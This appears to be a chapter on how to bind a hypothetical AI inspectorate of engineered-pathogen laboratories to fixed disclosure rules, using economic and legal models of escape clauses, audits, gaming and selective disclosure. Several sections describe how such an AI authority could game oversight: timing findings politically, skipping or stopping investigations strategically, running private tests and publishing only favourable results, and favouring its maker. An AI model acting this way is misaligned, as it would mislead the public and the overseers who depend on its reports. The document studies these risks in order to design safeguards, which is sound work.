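An authority that promises never to time its findings for political effect is in much the same position as this bank. It will sometimes have a reason to break the promise, and because people know this, they discount even its honest findings. A binding rule would help both the authority and the public.

But reputation is a weaker check on political bias than on inflation. Anyone can see when inflation is higher than the central bank promised, but people can't tell whether a finding was timed for an election or just happened to be ready then, as the dispute over ElBaradei's letter showed. People also adjust to a central bank that keeps trying to surprise them, while an authority may need to surprise voters only once to put a friendly government in office for years. And if the authority's mandate is about to expire, it may not last long enough for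 a damaged reputation to hurt it.

The kind of limit needed also depends on the direction of the bias. The bank in the model is always tempted towards more inflation, so a ceiling restrains it. The inspectorate's wish for public support may also push in one direction, towards alarm. But a preference between parties would favour publishing quickly when one party governs and slowly when the other does, so limits on the inspectorate would have to prevent both haste and delay.

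### Putting a price on departures

An escape clause lets the authority depart from the rule under stated conditions, with a stated penalty for doing so. An example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose that in 95 percent of months the right public warning is the standard notice, which has strength 0. In the other 5 percent, an emergency requires a warning of strength 10. The inspectorate benefits from public alarm, so it always prefers a warning 2 units stronger than the right one. The public's loss is the square of the gap between the warning it gets and the right one, which makes one large error worse than several small ones.

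| Arrangement | Loss in an ordinary month | Loss in an emergency | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discretion | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Strict rule | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Escape clause that costs 6 to invoke | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Escape clause that costs 3 to invoke | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The inspectorate's loss depends on how far the warning is from the one it prefers. In an ordinary month it prefers strength 2, so it would lose 4 by obeying the rule and 6 by invoking the clause, and it obeys. In an emergency it prefers strength 12 and would lose 144 by obeying, so it invokes the clause. The public then loses 4 from the exaggerated warning and 6 from the use of the clause, but this happens in only 5 percent of months, so the average loss is 0.5 a month.

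If the penalty for invoking is less than 4, the inspectorate does it every month. With a penalty of 3, the average loss is 7, which is worse than having no rule.

The figure of 0.5 applies if invoking the clause harms the public, for instance because emergency notices frighten people. If it harmed only the inspectorate, the public's average loss would be 0.2. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, argues that the penalty must fall on the decision-maker to have the right effect, and suggests cutting their salary and returning the money to the government's budget. An AI authority has no salary. Its overseers could cut its funds or its access to laboratories, but that would weaken enforcement and so hurt the public too. Designers could instead penalise each use of the clause in training, though outsiders would struggle to confirm how much weight the finished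 system gives to the penalty.

Choosing the right penalty for departing from the rule also requires knowing the size of the bias. If the inspectorate's bias were 3 instead of 2, it would lose 9 by obeying the rule in an ordinary month. It would therefore depart from the rule and incur the penalty of 6 every month, and the public would lose 15 on average, three times as much as under the strict rule. A penalty of 20 would be safer. With a bias of 2, the average loss would rise to 1.2, but the inspectorate would keep to the rule in ordinary months for any bias up to about 4.5. When nobody can measure an authority's bias, it is better to set the penalty too high than too low.

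Even a well-chosen penalty for departing from a rule may not prevent bad outcomes. Obstfeld considers a government that has fixed its exchange rate but can change it if it accepts a political penalty. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which raises unemployment and makes it more painful to hold the rate. The same penalty can therefore lead to a good outcome, in which the government devalues only after severe shocks, or a much worse one, in which the expectation of devaluation helps cause it. Unemployment can then stay high even in periods without a devaluation.

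Something similar could happen to the inspectorate. Suppose a rumour spreads that it is about to issue an emergency notice about a city. Residents leave, shops close, and governments demand a statement. Waiting for Monday would do so much harm that the inspectorate invokes the clause to calm people, which confirms that rumours can force it to speak. A rule that made it wait regardless of the rumour would stop people expecting this, but only if the inspectorate could not break the rule.

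### Verifying the emergency instead

If someone else can check the facts, the authority does not need to face a penalty. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies a principal who delegates spending decisions to an agent who knows more about what is needed but always wants to spend somewhat too much. The principal can pay for an audit that reveals the facts. If the audit is cheap enough, the best arrangement lets the agent spend freely up to a limit. To go above the limit, the agent has to request an audit, and then gets the amount the principal would have chosen.

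Economists call the agent's freedom below the limit "limited discretion", and it can be useful even though the agent is biased. Suppose the right strength for an ordinary warning is equally likely to be 0 or 3, and the inspectorate again adds 2 if it can. Full discretion gives an average squared error of 4, and the best fixed warning, 1.5, gives 2.25. If the inspectorate may choose any strength up to 3, it issues 2 when 0 is right and 3 when 3 is right, so the average squared error is 2. The cap does better because it lets the inspectorate use some of what it knows while limiting how much it can exaggerate.

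An audit also improves the escape clause. In the emergency example, verification would produce a warning of 10 instead of 12. If verification cost 6, the average loss would be 0.3 instead of 0.5. The inspectorate would have no reason to request an audit in an ordinary month, because the audit would only send it back to the standard notice. Halac and Yared also prove that auditing every case is never best, however little audits cost. But they assume that an audit reveals the truth perfectly, which is optimistic if the authority understands the evidence better than its auditors.

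Governments already use rules of this kind. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) explains that countries in the world trading system may set tariffs as they like below a negotiated cap, but must show that circumstances justify exceeding it. Germany tightened the escape clause in its budget rules in 2010. According to Halac and Yared, the old clause applied to a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which leaves much to interpretation. The new one requires a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is outside the government's control and has a major effect on its finances. Parliament must approve its use and a plan to repay the extra borrowing.

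The inspectorate could adopt the German idea that an emergency must be outside the control of whoever invokes it. Otherwise it could delay an inspection until the danger became urgent, then use the urgency to publish on a day it chose.

### A release on Saturday

In the case of the planned release, the disclosure rule makes the inspectorate wait 19 days. Even if the rule allowed notice within 24 hours, the notice would have to go to the public and every member state at the same time. An immediate public warning might save people near the laboratory, but it might also lead the conspirators to release the pathogen on Thursday. Telling only the local police could be better, unless the laboratory belongs to the government that controls them.

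More frequent publication would reduce the need for exceptions. If a danger can arise on any day and leaves three days to act, a monthly notice has about a 10 percent chance of coming in time, and a weekly notice about 43 percent. The inspectorate could also publish a short emergency bulletin every day, which would nearly always state that no emergency condition has been met. A warning would then change only the bulletin's content, not its date. But someone would still have to define an emergency. The 24-hour rule could cover credible evidence of a planned release as well as an actual escape, and specify what makes evidence credible. It could again treat the condition as met whenever assessors disagree, which matters more here because nobody can undo a release.

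### A finding that is dangerous to publish

Full disclosure creates the opposite problem when the evidence would teach people how to make a pathogen. Suppose inspectors find that the laboratory has discovered a much simpler way to produce a forbidden strain. A rule requiring the inspectorate to publish all its evidence would spread the method around the world, and no later correction could undo that.

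The exception here should be as narrow as possible. The inspectorate can withhold the method and still print the standard sentence, which tells voters what they need to know, that a government laboratory has probably broken the ban. If the rule let the inspectorate withhold an entire finding because one part was dangerous, it could withhold almost any embarrassing finding, since evidence about engineered pathogens usually contains something sensitive.

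Occasionally even the name of the site may be too revealing, for example if a laboratory has published so much about its research that a specialist could work out the method from its name. A temporary exception could then cover the whole finding. This exception is easier to abuse than one for urgent warnings, because the public can see when the inspectorate issues an extra notice but not when it withholds one. The inspectorate could print a line stating that it has withheld a finding and when the exception will expire. Nine days before an election, however, every party would try to persuade voters that the missing finding concerned its opponents. Reporting only the yearly number of withheld findings would avoid most of this speculation, but people would learn of any abuse up to a year late.

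### The message in an exception

Readers of an emergency notice learn, beyond what it states, that the inspectorate, or whoever decides for it, thought the matter too serious to wait for the scheduled date. If the election case appeared in an emergency notice nine days before the vote, instead of in the scheduled one four days before it, the stated probability of a breach would still be 80 percent. But the emergency notice would probably harm the governing party more, because it would also show that officials considered the matter urgent.

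Allowing exceptions also changes what silence means. Under a strict schedule, silence between dates means nothing, but if the inspectorate can publish at any time, its silence suggests that it knows of no emergency. If people later learn that it already had the laboratory finding, they will ask why it did not use the clause. The inspectorate can foresee all this, as well as how using the clause or not using it would affect the vote. If it were free to choose every day, it could act on such forecasts on any day.

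*Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann, 2003) helps explain why some exceptions destroy a commitment and others leave it intact. In Lohmann's account, officials keep a commitment because an audience would punish them for breaking it. Voters can punish heavily by removing a government, but most do not follow the technical details, so they punish justified and unjustified departures alike. Specialists can tell the difference but often have little power to punish. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a money supply target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. It explained its reasons to a small audience of experts, who accepted them, and its reputation did not suffer.

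The inspectorate is less likely than the Bundesbank to have its decisions judged away from public attention. The Bundesbank's missed targets drew little notice from the public, while an emergency notice about a pathogen is designed to attract it. Virologists could judge whether a planned release justified a special notice, but voters would hear about the notice before the virologists had finished reading it.

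Lohmann also borrows an idea from German engineering, the *Sollbruchstelle*, a cheaply replaced part designed to break under stress so that the rest of the machine survives. In a disclosure rule, the date could be that part. In an emergency, the inspectorate could publish early, but it would still have to use the standard wording, apply the 75 percent threshold for naming a laboratory and tell all governments together. If it also needed to lower the threshold or give a private warning, it would need separate permission for each, so that readers could see exactly which protection had been suspended.

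### Who should hold the key

The inspectorate should not decide by itself when its rule stops applying. The obvious alternatives are a list of automatic conditions, a panel of people and a court.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic conditions | They take effect at once and leave nobody a choice | They miss emergencies that nobody foresaw |
| Human panel | It can consider an unforeseen case within hours | Its members have governments, parties and careers |
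| Court | It gives reasons and can follow its earlier rulings | It may be slow, and it depends on the evidence it receives |

Automatic conditions are the best way to remove political intent, since they are part of the rule. But the strongest reason for an escape clause is that people can't list every emergency in advance, a problem Lohmann calls deep uncertainty. Central bankers could not have put German reunification into a formula in the 1970s, and the treaty's drafters will not think of every way to misuse biology.

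A human panel can deal with such cases, though its members could also see that a scandal nine days before a vote would hurt the government. Requiring seven of nine votes, from members whose governments have opposed interests, would make it harder for one side to use the clause, but it would also let three members block a warning that embarrassed their allies.

The panel can influence cases it never decides. In Lohmann's account, politicians can dismiss a central banker but lose something by doing so. The central banker gives way to them in extreme circumstances, just enough to avoid dismissal, so they never have to dismiss anyone. If the panel could also overrule the inspectorate's ordinary notices, the inspectorate might soften them in advance to avoid being overruled. The absence of interventions would then not show that the inspectorate was independent. The panel should therefore have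 power only over exceptions.

A court would be well suited to reviewing exceptions afterwards. Judges could examine the evidence without a deadline, publish their reasons, and give the panel precedents for later cases. They could also decide in advance whether the inspectorate may withhold dangerous knowledge, since that decision seldom has to be made within hours.

Even if an impartial panel decides on exceptions, the inspectorate could exert influence by choosing which cases to bring. If it asks for an exception only when an early notice would help its friends, the panel will approve a biased selection. The rule could prevent this by sending the panel every case in which the estimated chance of a release before the next notice is above, say, 10 percent. The panel should also occasionally see cases just below that level, without knowing which they are, to help it notice if the inspectorate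 has lowered its estimates to keep certain cases away from it.

A reasonable arrangement would use automatic conditions for the emergencies people can describe, the panel for the rest, and the court to review both. The panel could still act with political intent, but only in rare cases, and people could question its members in ways that might not work with the inspectorate.

### Rules, standards and good judgement

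Lawyers have long debated how much to decide in advance. A rule might forbid driving above 55 miles per hour, while a standard might forbid driving at an unsafe speed and leave someone to decide later what was unsafe. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the difference is that lawmakers work out the content of a rule before people act, while officials work out the content of a standard afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work at the start, which is more worthwhile when the same situation arises often.

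On this view, monthly notices about laboratories should follow a rule because there will be thousands of them. Writing a rule for each conceivable emergency seems wasteful, since most will never occur, but AI reduces the waste by drafting answers to thousands of invented cases with little effort. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law, so a rule may be as detailed as its drafters like. The remaining work falls to the people who must read and approve all those answers and watch for slanted ones.

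*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) explains that even a detailed rule will sometimes give the wrong result, because a rule is a generalisation. For example, setting the driving age at 16 bars some responsible 15-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. Schauer, like Rawls, holds that people who corrected each of these mistakes would be treating the rule as only a rule of thumb.

Schauer also asks who may make such corrections. American police officers need a court order for electronic surveillance except in certain emergencies. An officer might be right that surveillance without an order would do good in some other case, but acting on that judgment would mean rewriting the rule rather than applying it, and Schauer doubts that the officer should have that power. The same reasoning applies to an inspectorate that discovers an excellent reason to publish early, because the power to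 add exceptions belongs to someone else.

An intermediate position is to give rules what Schauer calls "presumptive" force, which he says they have in American law. Judges follow such rules unless the reasons against doing so are strong enough. He distinguishes this from letting officials decide in each case how much the rule should count, and notes that officials who reconsider their own role usually conclude that they should have more power. A panel that required overwhelming evidence before granting an exception would give the disclosure rule presumptive force. If an inspectorate instead reassessed the value of its rule each month, it would soon judge that value to be small in some months.

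Designers of AI systems face a similar choice between fixed instructions and trained judgement. The case for judgement is that a system which understands the purpose of its instructions can handle situations that nobody foresaw. An inspectorate with good judgement would see that a rule designed to protect people from pathogens should not keep it silent until Saturday. It might also be less likely to cause a disaster by following a badly worded instruction.

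The difficulty is knowing whether the judgement is impartial. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude models should by default be "unbiased and even-handed" on political and social topics, and OpenAI's Model Spec forbids steering users towards the assistant's own agenda. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models treat their own makers impartially. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts, and scored how favourable each answer was.

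Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own company's controversies more favourably than those of other companies. The researchers found no evidence of this for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The largest effect, for xAI, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean a model always defended its maker and condemned everyone else. The researchers don't know whether the companies intended the bias, and ordinary conversations would not have revealed it.

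The result matters for the inspectorate, even though the models were chatbots discussing the news rather than authorities deciding on emergencies. The inspectorate's builder would probably be a company that would rather not offend its home government. If the inspectorate had a similar bias, it might sincerely judge an emergency to be slightly less urgent when the laboratory belonged to that government, and no single decision would look wrong. In the worked example, a modest price would control a bias this small, but there the designers knew its size and direction.

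Judgement is therefore most useful before a decision, for finding cases that the rule handles badly and explaining them to the people who can grant an exception. The inspectorate could tell the panel that Saturday's release falls outside the 24-hour condition and that following the rule will cause deaths, without needing the power to publish on its own judgement.

### Changing the rule

Some cases show that the rule itself is bad, and making an exception for one case doesn't fix the rule. Laboratories might develop a method that the inspectorate's detector can't recognise, or the standard sentence might mislead readers in many languages. A disclosure rule that nobody could amend would get steadily worse as such problems accumulated.

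If the rule is too easy to amend, however, a council regains its discretion, since it could move the threshold so that a laboratory it already knew about falls on the other side. Kydland and Prescott found that even the best plan has this weakness, because once people have acted on it, a policymaker who reconsiders usually finds that a different plan would now be better.

A promise still has some value even if whoever made it can drop it at any time. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) uses the term "quasi commitment" for a central bank that makes the best plan it can but has a constant chance of abandoning it. The framework covers everything from full commitment to full discretion. If the chance of abandonment were 2 percent a month, a rule would have a 78 percent chance of lasting a year and a 30 percent chance of lasting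 five. Governments deciding whether to let inspectors in would want a rule that was much more likely to last.

The Bundesbank's history suggests that slow amendment can work. Germany made major changes to its central banking system in 1957 and 1992. Lohmann reports that the federal government got roughly what it wanted each time, but only after delay and political damage, because the regional governments resisted. They cared little about inflation but wanted to protect their right to appoint members of the bank's council. The changes did not disrupt the economy. By contrast, countries that left the gold standard, which tied their currencies to gold, often severely harmed their economies by doing so, because the system had no gentler way to adjust under pressure.

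Amendments to the inspectorate's rules could require a large majority of member states, including some that had recently been the subject of findings and some that had not. Approved amendments could then be delayed, like new disclosure rules, until every member had held its next scheduled election. The inspectorate could propose changes and publish its reasons, but it should have no vote.

A delay of several years is dangerous if the defect is serious. Suppose researchers show that the detector confuses a common vaccine strain with a forbidden pathogen. If the panel had to wait for elections before fixing this, it would condemn innocent laboratories every month. A faster procedure could let the panel correct the scientific method, but not the threshold or the calendar, and the correction could expire after a year unless the member states confirmed it. Outside scientists could test the correction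 on anonymous samples before anyone recalculated the pending cases, so that the panel couldn't use it to clear or accuse a particular laboratory. The timing of the correction would still matter politically if the vaccine laboratory belonged to a government facing an election.

Slow amendment also raises a question of legitimacy, because the people who write a rule bind their successors. A common defence uses the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The crew were right to tie him tighter when he begged for release, because they were following his own considered wishes. In Lohmann's more practical version of the argument, parties that know they may lose power can all gain by giving up the chance to manipulate policy while they govern.

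But a government elected ten years after the treaty, unlike Ulysses, never asked to be bound. It may want a lower threshold because it has thought carefully about the dangers of engineered pathogens, not because it has been tempted away from its better judgement. Treating its disagreement as weakness of will would conveniently let the treaty's drafters win an argument after leaving office. Schauer makes the related point that authority in general looks quite different to those who impose it than to those who have to obey it.

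The disclosure rule is easier to defend than many constitutional limits because it binds an AI authority that has no claim to govern itself and leaves voters free to respond to a finding as they like. Later governments lose only the power to influence, quickly and case by case, what the inspectorate publishes about them and their rivals. They can still change the rule for everyone if they persuade enough others and are willing to wait. The treaty could also give each generation a real decision by making the rule expire after 20 years unless the members adopt it again. Fixing the expiry date from the start would keep anyone from choosing a convenient moment for the debate.

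## How fixed rules are gamed, and how compliance can be checked

People who know what triggers a disclosure rule can game it by changing their behaviour to get the result they want, meeting the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. Laboratories can keep their activities just outside the rule's scope, rival governments can deliberately trigger it, and politicians can limit the evidence available to the inspectorate. The inspectorate can also game its own rule by choosing what to investigate.

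### Laboratories and rivals

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a circuit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that an object is not in orbit until it has circled the Earth at least once, so the missile complied with the treaty. The missile also avoided the American early warning system. The Soviets did not accept a ban covering such missiles until 1979.

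The inspectorate's threshold has a similar gap if it applies to each site separately. Suppose a government splits a forbidden programme among three laboratories, so that the evidence at each supports only a 40 percent probability of a violation. If the three estimates are independent, the chance that at least one laboratory is breaking the ban is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent, but no site reaches the 75 percent threshold. The rule could add a second calculation for all laboratories under common control. The government might then move the work into nominally private companies, so the drafters would have to keep revising the definition of control.

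Rules are also easier to game when the dates are known in advance. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency lets many air pollution monitors run only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) compared those days with the others, using satellite readings from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution around the monitors was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, and over 7 percent lower when the county had recently come close to the legal limit. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor was retired. Cities were also 10 percent more likely to issue pollution warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

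The inspectorate can keep its monthly notices and still avoid this problem, because publishing on a public schedule does not require inspecting on one. It could choose inspection dates at random or use sensors that run all the time. Continuous monitoring costs more, though. According to Zou, an air monitor cost about $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 to run one day in six.

A rival can also set off the trigger deliberately, for example by ordering synthetic DNA in another country's name. The strict detector described earlier flags 8 violators and 2 innocent laboratories, so 80 percent of its alerts are correct. If rivals plant convincing evidence at 5 more innocent laboratories, only 8 of 15 alerts (53 percent) are correct, and the inspectorate should name none of the 15 laboratories on that evidence alone. A rival who knows the publication schedule can plant evidence just before the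 cut-off, leaving little time for checks before an election. The rule could therefore require at least one piece of evidence that is hard for an outsider to plant, such as a sample that inspectors took themselves.

### How predictable enforcement should be

Whether to announce exactly where rules will be enforced depends on how hard people are to deter. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares school tests to speed traps, since a school can announce exactly what a test will cover, just as police can announce where they will be. He concludes that announcing the exact requirements works best for students who find learning hard, because they need concentrated incentives.

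The same reasoning applies to inspections. Suppose there are 100 laboratories, the inspectorate can visit 20 of them a year, and the penalty for being caught in a violation is 10 units. If the inspectorate announces which 20 it will visit, those 20 comply and the other 80 can break the rules without being caught. If it keeps the list secret, every laboratory faces a 20 percent chance of a visit and an expected penalty of 2 units for a violation.

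| Gain from breaking the ban | Laboratories that comply if the list is public | Laboratories that comply if the list is secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 |

A secret list deters violations much better than a public one when temptation is weak, and worse when it is strong. But the inspectorate also wants to catch violators. If the gain from a violation is 3, it would catch 20 violators with a secret list and none with a public one.

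An intermediate arrangement can deter more laboratories than either. The inspectorate could pick 66 laboratories at random, announce that all 20 visits will be to laboratories in that group, and keep secret which 20 it will visit. Each of the 66 then faces a 30.3 percent chance of a visit and an expected penalty of just over 3, so all 66 comply. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that concentrating enforcement at random in this way can be part of an optimal strategy, and reports support for the theory in Belgian police data on traffic.

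Uncertainty about how they will be rewarded can also stop people from concentrating on whatever is easiest to measure. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite law schools that cut their full-time student numbers to raise median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to improve a ranking. In their model, each worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which one they find easier. If the employer publishes fixed rewards for each task, it cannot get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. If it commits to choosing between two reward formulas at random, a worker who dislikes risk will work on both tasks.

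Suppose a laboratory has a safety budget of 10, and each unit of effort costs 1 for record-keeping and 1.2 for physical security. If the inspectorate always gives the two equal weight, the laboratory spends everything on records. If a coin toss will decide which one counts, a laboratory whose satisfaction rises with the square root of its score puts about 5.5 units of effort into records and 3.8 into security.

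A laboratory that is indifferent to risk would still put everything into records. A government with hundreds of laboratories may be nearly indifferent, since good and bad luck average out across them. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published formula does better than a lottery if the worker is not risk-averse enough, if the worker has no private knowledge about the tasks, or if the employer has little need for balance between them. Uncertainty also burdens everyone who faces it. But the lottery is compatible with precommitment, because the employer announces it and its odds, and only the result, which has not been drawn yet, remains unknown.

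### Designing a rule that people will try to game

Designers can predict how people will game a rule and allow for that, instead of hiding the rule. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a test of this approach in Kenya, where lenders use records of people's phone use to decide whom to lend to. The researchers gave 1,557 people an app that recorded their phone use, and offered them up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app guessed that they were, for instance, high earners.

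The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to fake by paying randomly chosen participants for single behaviours, such as 3 shillings for each text message, and recording how much those behaviours changed. In their model, if a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour and the difficulty of faking it is c, people raise that behaviour by β/c. Outgoing calls were about 14 times as hard to fake as outgoing texts, according to the study's online appendix (2026). The robust rules gave less weight to behaviours that people could easily change, even when those behaviours had been good predictors before anyone had a reason to fake them.

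In this model, gaming does harm mainly when some people are better at it than others. If everybody games equally, the designer can subtract the same amount from each score. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, estimated that people near the top of the range found gaming 2.5 times as easy as people near the bottom.

Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the exact formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour. Publishing the formula reduced the performance of ordinary rules by 23 percent, but that of robust rules, which anticipate manipulation, by only 9.3 percent. The loss was therefore 59 percent smaller with robust rules, though the margin of error on that figure is wide.

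The experiment was a mild test, however. Its predictions were weak, since phone use explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income in the 2020 version. Participants were also competing for a few dollars a week, while a government hiding a pathogen programme would have years and a large budget. The inspectorate couldn't safely measure how hard it is to fake evidence by paying laboratories to try, but it could hire teams to try in exercises.

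The method suits a precommitted rule better than the usual approach of keeping the formula secret and retraining the system whenever people learn to beat it. Björkegren and colleagues note that repeated retraining may never reach a stable formula. Retraining would also give the inspectorate regular chances to change its rule after seeing who was about to meet the threshold.

### Governments that control the evidence

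Politicians who dislike a fixed rule's results can interfere with its inputs. They can refuse inspectors entry, cut the budget for laboratory tests, or appoint friendly people to certify samples. They can also punish officials for an accurate result, as the American president did when he fired the labour statistics commissioner. Zou cites earlier research on another method, in which state governments choose where to place their air quality monitors.

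The most direct way to game the rule is to refuse inspectors access to a laboratory, because the estimated probability of a breach may then never reach the 75 percent threshold. The rule could count the refusal as evidence. Suppose the probability of a breach is 20 percent beforehand, and 90 percent of violators refuse entry. If only 5 percent of innocent laboratories refuse, a refusal raises the probability to 82 percent, which meets the threshold. If 40 percent of innocent laboratories refuse, perhaps to protect commercial secrets, a refusal raises it only to 36 percent. The treaty would have to fix these rates before any refusal, since otherwise the inspectorate could name or clear the government by choosing the rate that gave the result it wanted.

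A simpler protection is to publish every refusal in the next notice, with its date, whatever the probability. The inspectorate could also publish how many tests it ran and how many it could not afford. Readers would then know whether a laboratory was missing from the notice because it had a clean result or because it was not tested.

### Choosing what to find out

A duty to disclose applies only to what an authority knows, so it can discourage the authority from learning more. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) analysed this problem in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40, and only the seller can test it. If the law requires sellers to publish test results, buyers take silence to mean that the seller has not tested, and they pay the average, 70. A seller who tests and publishes the result also receives 70 on average, and so has no reason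 to pay for a test.

If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result and offer only 40, so the seller does better by testing and publishing whatever it finds. A duty to disclose removes that suspicion, and with it the seller's reason to test. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) found a related trade-off in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. For a given level of knowledge among firms, consumers learn more when disclosure is compulsory, but firms seek more knowledge when they may withhold bad news.

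The inspectorate could avoid gathering evidence for political reasons. Suppose it estimates 70 percent for a laboratory, and one more test would move that estimate to either 90 or 20. The chance of 90 must be about 71 percent, because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average 70. An inspectorate that wanted to protect the governing party could skip the test, say nothing, and still comply fully with its disclosure trigger.

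The inspectorate could also stop investigations early to name more laboratories. Suppose 30 of 100 suspects are violators. If the inspectorate investigated every case until it was certain, it would name 30. If it instead named each suspect as soon as the estimated probability of a violation reached 75 percent, and kept investigating the others until it had cleared them, it could name up to 40, because 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4. Ten of those 40 would be innocent. The inspectorate would have reported every probability honestly, and the extra names would come entirely from its choice of when to stop.

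The disclosure rule therefore has to cover investigation as well. It should state which leads the inspectorate must follow, which tests it runs, in what order, and when it stops. The inspectorate could choose the rest of its cases by lottery. This makes investigations somewhat less efficient, since a good investigator follows hunches that no protocol would include. The inspectorate could keep a few free choices each month if it published how it had used them.

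The AI authority's actions can reveal its suspicions before it publishes anything. If inspectors visit only laboratories they suspect, reporters who see them at the airport can infer that a laboratory is under suspicion. If a lottery decides 16 of every 20 visits, there is only a 20 percent chance that suspicion prompted any given visit.

### Private tests

An authority that can choose its tests in private may be able to influence people as much as one bound by a carefully designed rule. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026; first circulated in 2025) considers a sender that runs tests and discloses only the results it likes. The sender cannot fake a result, but nobody else knows how many tests it ran.

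Their main example also applies to the inspectorate. Suppose a suspected laboratory is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the public backs forced entry if it thinks guilt is at least 75 percent likely. The test flags every guilty laboratory and 20 percent of innocent ones. A positive result from a single test would mean a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83 percent chance of guilt. But the inspectorate repeats the test as often as it can and publishes only one positive result, if it gets any. Half the time it can run the test only once, a quarter of the time twice, an eighth of the time three times, and so on.

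An innocent laboratory then has a one in three chance of producing a positive result at some point. The public knows this and lowers its estimate accordingly:

P(guilty | published positive) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 75%

That is just enough for the public to back forced entry, which it does in two-thirds of cases, although only half the suspects are guilty. No binding rule could win public backing more often. So the kind of influence that raised backing from 30 to 60 percent under the persuasive alert rule doesn't always require a binding rule.

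Arieli and Stewart prove that this holds if the sender can always run at least one test and the audience has a response that the sender likes no better than any response it would get under the best binding rule. The second condition always holds for a sender who wants the same outcome whatever the truth. But they prove only that such an equilibrium exists. It relies on the public reacting badly if the inspectorate publishes an unexpected kind of test, and real audiences might not react that way.

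Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) show in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* when private testing hurts the sender rather than helps. In their model, the sender publicly commits to a first test but may then run others in secret. Suppose the public supports a visit to a laboratory if it thinks guilt is at least one-third likely, and closure if at least two-thirds likely. The inspectorate prefers closure, and the public initially thinks guilt is 20 percent likely. The inspectorate's best binding rule would raise the public's estimate to exactly one-third in 60 percent of cases, which is enough to win support for a visit.

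If the inspectorate can keep testing in private, people will ask why it stopped. If it had found proof of guilt, it would have shown it and obtained closure, so its failure to do so suggests that a further test went badly. The public's belief in guilt then falls below one-third, and support for the visit disappears. Dai and colleagues prove that this problem can arise when the sender could gain from a further secret test and the audience is uncertain enough about how many tests the sender can run. In the forced-entry example, the public has no stronger response to offer, so the inspectorate would gain nothing from further tests.

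If everyone knows how many tests the sender can run, the sender can prove it has hidden nothing by using its remaining tests on trivial questions and publishing all the results. The inspectorate could have a fixed stock of numbered test kits and account for every one each month, including the unused ones.

A legal duty to report does not guarantee compliance. Dai and colleagues cite a study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre of 4,209 clinical trials that had to submit results under American law in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9 percent met the one-year deadline. They also mention Merck, which delayed publishing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. Such delays are more common than falsification, which usually brings harsher penalties. Outsiders could calculate the compliance rate for the trials because they knew which ones had to report. They could not do the same for investigations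 kept secret.

### Prearranged share trades

The closest precedent for a rule meant to prove that someone lacked intent comes from American securities law. Company executives own shares and often know things that investors do not, so almost any sale can look like insider trading. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 10b5-1, which gives executives a defence if they trade under a plan made in advance. They must adopt the plan when they have no important secret information. The plan must fix the amounts, prices and dates of the trades, or a formula for them, and leave the executives no influence over the trades afterwards.

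Researchers soon found signs of abuse. In *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009), Alan Jagolinzer found that executives' planned sales tended to come after good company performance and before bad performance. Executives who used plans did better than colleagues who traded without them, and they tended to cancel plans to sell when good news was on the way. In *Gaming the System* (2021), Larcker, Lynch and colleagues examined more than 20,000 plans and identified three warning signs: a short wait before the first trade, a plan for only one trade, and trading that began before the company's next earnings report. Sales under such plans often came before large falls in the share price.

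The SEC tightened the rule in December 2022. The table shows the main changes for directors and officers, with equivalent protections for the inspectorate.

| Weakness | Change in 2022 | Equivalent for the inspectorate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trading soon after adopting a plan | A wait of at least 90 days, or until two business days after the company reports that quarter's results if later, up to 120 days | A delay before any new disclosure rule applies |
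| Keeping several plans and choosing among them | A ban on most overlapping plans | One rule for each kind of finding |
| Plans for a single trade | No more than one such plan in 12 months | No rules written for one laboratory |
| Secret plans | Quarterly disclosure when someone adopts or ends a plan | Publication of every adoption, suspension and change |

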